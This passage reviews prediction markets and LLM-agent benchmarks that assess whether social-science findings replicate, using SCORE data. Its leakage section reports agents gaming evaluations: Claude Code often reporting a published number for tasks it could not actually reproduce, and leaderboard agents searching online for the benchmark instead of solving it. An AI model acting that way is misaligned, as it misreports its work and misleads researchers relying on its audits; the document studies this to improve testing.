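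With so few claims, luck also affects which teams beat the baseline. A team that forecast only 0.3 or 0.7, with perfect calibration, would have an average score of 0.21 over many claims, but on a set of 41 it would fail to beat the 0.25 baseline about 8% of the time. A team that assigned the same two numbers at random would beat the baseline about 10% of the time, and more than a quarter of the time if it could submit three independent random sets and keep the best. The count of eight successful teams is therefore a rough guide to how many had a useful method.

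The teams probably learned something general about which claims replicate, but their probabilities did not transfer well. The scores can still help a funder decide which studies to repeat first, because that mainly requires a ranking, which still works if all the scores are somewhat too high. An official who wants to act on a score of 0.9 needs that score to be accurate, and would first have to check the program against replication outcomes from the same kind of research.

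### Markets of people and software agents

Researchers from the Penn State group behind Synthetic Markets let people trade alongside their software agents to test whether human traders could correct a machine forecaster's errors. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports on these markets, which the researchers ran in April 2023, before SCORE's outcomes were public.

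The agents in these markets are much simpler than LLM agents. The team described each paper with 41 features, such as its statistical results, its authors' records and its journal. Each agent starts at the position of one past study in this 41-dimensional space. It buys only "will replicate" contracts if that study replicated, and only "will not replicate" contracts if it failed. It trades when a new paper falls within a region around its position, and the region changes with the price. During training, profitable agents survived and produced slightly altered copies.

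A formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule sets the price. If people and agents have bought *y* "will replicate" contracts and *n* "will not replicate" contracts, the price of a "will replicate" contract is 1 / (1 + e^((*n* − *y*)/*b*)). The constant *b* controls how far each trade moves the price. If *b* is 100, for example, buying ten "will replicate" contracts in a new market raises their price from 0.50 to about 0.52. The closing price is the market's confidence score.

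The agents trained on 402 replication outcomes, 89 of them from SCORE. These included 252 from psychology and 99 from economics, but only 6 from political science and 5 from education. The test set was another 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. Ninety-seven researchers took part, many of them in markets for more than one field. They received the papers two days in advance and had $25 to trade in each 12-hour market. They kept their final cash from one market chosen at random. Each agent had $500 so that it would not run out.

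The table shows the mean absolute error, the average gap between the closing price and the outcome. Only three fields had a market where all the traders were human.

| Field | Claims that replicated | Agents only | People and agents | People only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economics | 3 of 5 | 0.452 | 0.411 | 0.414 |
| Sociology | 3 of 5 | 0.472 | 0.424 | 0.536 |
| Psychology | 2 of 5 | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.378 |
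| Marketing | 3 of 5 | 0.430 | 0.490 | – |
| Political science | 3 of 5 | 0.480 | 0.386 | – |
| Education | 3 of 5 | 0.458 | 0.488 | – |

In Chakravorti and colleagues' results, the hybrid markets did worse than agents alone in marketing and education, and much worse than people alone in psychology. These results do not support their conclusion that the hybrid markets "consistently matched or outperformed" both alternatives.

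The agents were also easy to beat. Their closing prices all fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so the agents-only market predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, but only 17 did. Reviewers on the preprint-review site PREreview, who prepared their critical review with help from AI models, point out that this is practically the same as giving a constant answer. They also ask why the agents did worst in psychology, the field with the most training data. This is probably because fewer of the psychology claims replicated. A fixed price of 0.667, the agents' average, would have produced an error of 0.533 in psychology and 0.467 in every other field, close to the agents' actual errors.

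Adding up the published prices and outcomes gives a fairer comparison. In the next table, a price above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the claim will replicate.

| Forecast | Correct, all 30 claims | Brier score, all 30 | Correct, 15 claims with all three markets | Brier score, those 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents only | 17 | 0.249 | 8 | 0.262 |
| People and agents | 16 | 0.246 | 7 | 0.258 |
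| People only | – | – | 9 | 0.244 |
| Always 0.57 | 17 | 0.246 | 8 | 0.250 |

The hybrid markets did no better than giving every claim a 57% chance of replicating, which was the test set's overall replication rate and which no forecaster would have known in advance. Their small lead over the agents depends on the five political science claims. Without those claims, the agents do better, with a Brier score of 0.248 compared with 0.260 for the hybrid markets.

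Mean absolute error is also a poor way to compare forecasts, because it rewards overconfidence. Answering 1 for all 30 claims would have produced an error of 0.433, lower than the hybrid markets' 0.454 and the agents' 0.470. The Brier score for those answers would also have been 0.433, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 for every claim.

The hybrid markets' clearest advantage over people alone was in sociology, but it may come from a typing error. For one claim that replicated, the results list a people-only price of 0.23 but also say that people predicted it would replicate, so one of the two entries must be wrong. If the price was really 0.77, the same as in the hybrid market, the people-only error in sociology falls from 0.536 to 0.428, almost equal to the hybrid's 0.424. People alone would then have been right on 10 of the 15 claims, with a Brier score of 0.208.

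For one psychology claim, which did not replicate, the final market price was 0.17 when only people traded, 0.71 when only agents traded and 0.57 when both did. The agents had larger budgets and their prices tended to settle near 0.67, which may have pulled the mixed market away from a correct human forecast. With so few claims this could be chance, but it suggests that a hybrid market needs agents that can identify claims unlikely to replicate before it can improve on people trading alone.

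## Testing AI agents that reanalyse and replicate studies

In 2026 two research groups used SCORE's data to test whether LLM agents can establish a replication outcome by finding new data, choosing an analysis, running it and judging the result. This involves more work than forecasting the outcome, which takes only a judgement about the original claim.

An accuracy of 77% is less impressive for an agent that analyses the same data as the human replicators than for a forecaster without the data. Some replications fail by chance, which limits how accurate a forecaster can be. The agent does not face this limit because its data already include the chance variation in the sample, so it could in principle match every human verdict.

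### ReplicatorBench

The Center for Open Science and researchers at three US universities released the benchmark ReplicatorBench in February 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), it covers the whole replication process and requires agents to register a plan before they run an analysis. It contains 39 SCORE replications split into 3,128 graded steps. Twenty of the replications met the human team's criteria for success and 19 did not, so an agent that always reported success would be right about half the time. All 39 use existing data from the web, so agents don't have to recruit participants.

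The work has three stages:

- Extraction. The agent receives the original paper and the focal claim, and fills in 24 fields of information about the study. It then searches the web for suitable new data, without any suggested links. The answer key is the list of data sources in the human team's registration.
- Generation. The agent writes a 30-field analysis plan, which a grader compares with the human plan. It then sets up the software, runs the code and fixes errors. The grader checks ten steps of this work.
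- Interpretation. The agent reads the output, reports the statistics and decides whether they meet the criteria for success. An inconclusive answer counts as wrong.

The developers tested agents built on four OpenAI models. In the main test, the agents received the new data, even if their own search for it had failed, and the human team's code, which they had to translate into Python. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

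| | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting information (human annotators: 71) | 64 | 61 | 58 | 63 |
| Searches that found every required data source | 16% | 16% | 11% | 16% |
| Planning | 79 | 84 | 77 | 69 |
| Running the analysis | 95 | 95 | 80 | 69 |
| Interpreting the result | 91 | 95 | 82 | 87 |
| Verdict matched the human verdict | 77% | 67% | 62% | 49% |

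Finding data was by far the weakest skill. The search results are all multiples of one nineteenth, so they probably come from the benchmark's first version, which had 19 studies according to *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026). If so, GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 studies and every required source for three. Working alone, it would usually have lacked some of the data it needed. People had already found the data for it when it reached 77% agreement on verdicts (30 of 39 cases). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 87%.

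Agents that scored high for running code could still reach the wrong verdict, partly because the ten checks behind those scores cover matters such as installing software, fixing errors and recording output. They do not compare the agent's numbers with the human team's. In one run, an agent translated a script from the statistical language R and left out the step that loads the data, so the program crashed. The agent then added a line to load a file called "data_clean", but the original script used "data_clean_5pct". Both files existed, so the repaired program ran without an error to alert the agent, and it gave the wrong answer.

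The developers also tested GPT-5 without the human-written code. Its planning score rose because it spent more time exploring the data before writing its own program, but its interpretation score and its agreement with the human verdicts fell. This condition is closer to real replication work, where nobody has written the code yet. Some of the new disagreements may not be errors, since two competent analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data.

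The stage scores are rough because a language model, GPT-4o, assigned them. Its grades correlated at 0.66 with human grades on a sample of 128 steps, and at only 0.40 with GPT-5's grades. When GPT-5 graded the stages instead, its own planning score fell from 79 to 54, and GPT-4o's interpretation score fell from 82 to 53. The verdict comparison is more reliable because it does not depend on a grader.

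All four models are now out of date, and agents have become much better at running code. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which compares agents on shared tests, declared a benchmark for rerunning published code solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5% with manual grading. Newer models may therefore do better on ReplicatorBench, but their ability to find data and judge results needs separate testing. The Center for Open Science announced in June 2026 that the leaderboard had accepted ReplicatorBench and would keep producing new results. In November, the leaderboard's front page listed nine benchmarks but not ReplicatorBench. According to the same page, the leaderboard had paused adding new models.

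### Language models as reanalysts

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger set of studies but left out the search for data. For each of 180 SCORE studies, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a one-sentence claim, a dataset and the paper. The model had to choose one reasonable analysis, write the code for it without seeing the original study's code, and report a single result. It analysed each study five times, and the researchers averaged the effect sizes and took the majority conclusion.

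They call this reproducibility, but in SCORE's terms it mostly tests robustness, because the model chose its own analysis. Where the original data were unavailable, the model analysed data from a SCORE replication, which is closer to testing replicability.

Eleven studies produced no usable effect size. The table shows how often results for the other 169 agreed with the original paper. Its last row is calculated from the published percentages.

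| Studies | Analyst | Same conclusion | Cohen's d within 0.05 | Cohen's d within 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 169 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 24% | 50% |
| 82 that people also reanalysed | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 40% | 65% |
| The same 82 | People | 83% | 28% | 66% |
| The other 87 | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 66% | about 8% | about 36% |

Two other models gave similar results. GPT-5.5 reached the original conclusion in 81% of studies and came within 0.05 of the original effect in 34%. For GLM-5.1, whose weights are public, the figures were 83% and 31%.

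The human results come from SCORE's robustness study. Most of those 82 studies had their original data, which Holtdirk and colleagues say explains the higher match rate there. The use of replication data probably explains much of the low rate in the other 87. Effects usually shrank in SCORE's replications, so even a correct analysis of replication data would often fail to match the original effect, which the researchers used for scoring. Scoring these cases against what SCORE's replicators found in the same data would separate the model's mistakes from failed replications.

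Agreement with the original paper is also a poor measure of accuracy because every claim in the set was a positive finding. A program that always answered "same conclusion" would score 100%, yet it would get only about half of the ReplicatorBench verdicts right. In the 82-study comparison, people departed from the original conclusion in 14 studies and the model in only four, so the model supported the original conclusion in at least ten studies where the human reanalyses did not. An audit is meant to find such cases, but they all count as successes in the 95% agreement rate. The people may have been wrong in some of them, though the comparison cannot show which.

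### Why did the model's estimates differ from people's?

Across the 82 studies, the model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones but at only 0.11 with the averages from human reanalysts. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest this is because people were free to choose their own analyses, while the model's instructions kept it closer to the paper. The prompt did tell the model to use the methods section as a guide.

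A second experiment casts doubt on this explanation. The researchers repeated the test without the methods section, and again with only the abstract. The share of effects within 0.05 of the original was 24% with the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. If the methods section had kept the model close to the original analysis, removing it should have lowered this share. These figures cover the full sample, though, so the methods section could still have mattered more in the 82 studies.

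Extreme values may partly explain the weak correlation of 0.11. The published regression results imply that the human averages varied almost five times as much across studies as the model's estimates, and more than twice as much as the original effects. A few very large human estimates could produce that spread and hide a closer match in the remaining studies. Comparing the effects by rank would reduce the influence of those estimates. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.32.

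Holtdirk and colleagues propose that the abstract served almost as well as the full paper because the claim and the structure of the dataset guide the model to one plausible analysis, so further detail changes little. This is believable for a tidy dataset with one obvious outcome variable. But the human analysts worked with the same claims and data, so the same cues should have led them to similar analyses, which makes the low correlation between the model's results and theirs harder to explain.

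The test may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a benefit from the methods section. Even with the full paper, the model matched the original effect in only about 40 of 169 studies, and replication data limited how many more it could match. Repeating the comparison only on studies with original data would be a fairer test of whether the methods section helps.

Alternatively, the model may have followed the claim's wording, which always stated the direction of the expected effect. Prompts that asked for a supportive or a sceptical approach changed agreement only slightly, to 82% and 77% respectively. This is some evidence against the idea that the model was simply following the wording, but both prompts also told it to remain fair. Stronger instructions can have large effects. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) compared a sceptical prompt with one that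 encouraged the model to search for supportive results. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Giving the model reversed claims, or data with the effect removed, would test more directly whether its conclusions depend on the data.

### Leakage of published outcomes

An agent can also get the right answer from the published result without doing the work. That result may be in the model's training data, in the files the agent receives or on the web.

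SCORE's papers date from 2009 to 2018, so any current model may have trained on them. Holtdirk and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 what it remembered about each study without giving it the data. It reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers, and none of the effect sizes it recalled came within 0.20 of the original. They also read records of the model's reasoning and found no sign of copying. Results were similar whether or not the original code was public. These checks make direct recall unlikely, but the researchers acknowledge that a model might still have learned from a paper which analysis to run, even if it cannot recite the result.

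Giving the agent the full paper creates a more obvious leak, because the paper usually contains the answer. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Without the paper, Anthropic's Claude Code always correctly reported that it could not reproduce the result. With the paper, it did so only 63% of the time and otherwise tended to take the published number. Holtdirk and colleagues told their model not to copy published results, but their abstract-only test is a better safeguard. The model did about as well without the results tables, so copying from them probably explains little of its success.

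Web access matters more for ReplicatorBench because its agents have to search for data. The benchmark's stated limitations do not mention leakage. The models it tested came out before SCORE's main results in April 2026, so they are unlikely to have learned the outcomes in training. Newer models may have learned them, and an agent searching today could find the human team's registration or final report. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, inspected agents' logs and found that some had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Blocking SCORE's pages and checking the logs would reduce this risk.

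Comparing a model's performance on material published before and after its training cutoff can also detect leakage. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code did as well on papers published after its cutoff (96% of tasks) as on earlier ones (93%). SCORE has no papers recent enough for this comparison. Secrecy prevented leakage in the markets that Chakravorti and colleagues ran, but new tests on SCORE cannot rely on secrecy.

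### The wider benchmark and its missing human baseline

ReplicatorBench is the first part of a larger Center for Open Science (COS) project, funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, that could avoid this problem. COS announced in 2025 that it plans to test agents on replications whose outcomes nobody has observed yet. Expert teams will assess a subset of the papers and agents will assess all of them. The experts will not know which studies other researchers are testing for replication, robustness or reproducibility, so this cannot influence their judgements.

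No results from this comparison appear to be public as of early December 2026. The Center for Open Science's project page, *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, lists only the launch and ReplicatorBench as milestones. The closest thing to a human baseline so far is the extraction score in ReplicatorBench, where three trained annotators averaged 71 and the best model scored 64.

COS is developing a robustness benchmark to test whether agents' analytical choices are consistent and justified, and whether their results vary as much as those of human analysts. Later phases will test agents on peer review and on designing their own studies.

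### Benchmarks that do not use SCORE

Other projects have used agents to check research on a larger scale, but often without independent human verdicts for comparison. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, developed a method called agentic multiverse analysis. One agent lists the choices an analyst could make, a second rejects invalid options, a third runs the remaining combinations and a fourth reviews the work. The method produced 1,755 estimates for ten studies from a management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. The published effects usually kept their direction but often did not remain statistically significant.

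These findings depend on the second agent's judgement of what is valid. In three papers, it rejected the original authors' main choice. This could mean that the papers have a serious flaw or that the agent made a mistake, and no independent human reanalysis was available to help decide which.

*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from SEER-Repro, a benchmark of 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. Most of the failures came from data problems, such as records that are no longer available, and the researchers attributed only 11% of them to the agent.

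Their agents then tried alternative analyses and flagged 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings as potentially fragile. A medical expert on the team examined ten of the flagged cases. In nine, the alternative analysis was less defensible than the original or added only a minor qualification. The tenth needed further review. Ten cases are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but they suggest that an agent's warning is weak evidence until an expert has examined it.

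Human-checked failures also come from sources other than SCORE. REPRO-Bench, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used in *PaperRepro*, draws largely on a human effort to reproduce 110 economics and political science papers, and includes papers with weak reproducibility. It tests whether the authors' data and code give the published results. By contrast, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* uses only papers that had already passed a journal's human check, so it cannot show whether an agent would recognise a paper that should fail.

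SCORE adds claims that failed when people tested them with new data, along with the plans and reports for those tests. A benchmark built on this material can count how often an agent accepts a claim that failed and how often it rejects one that succeeded. ReplicatorBench does this for 39 of the 296 replication attempts that SCORE completed.
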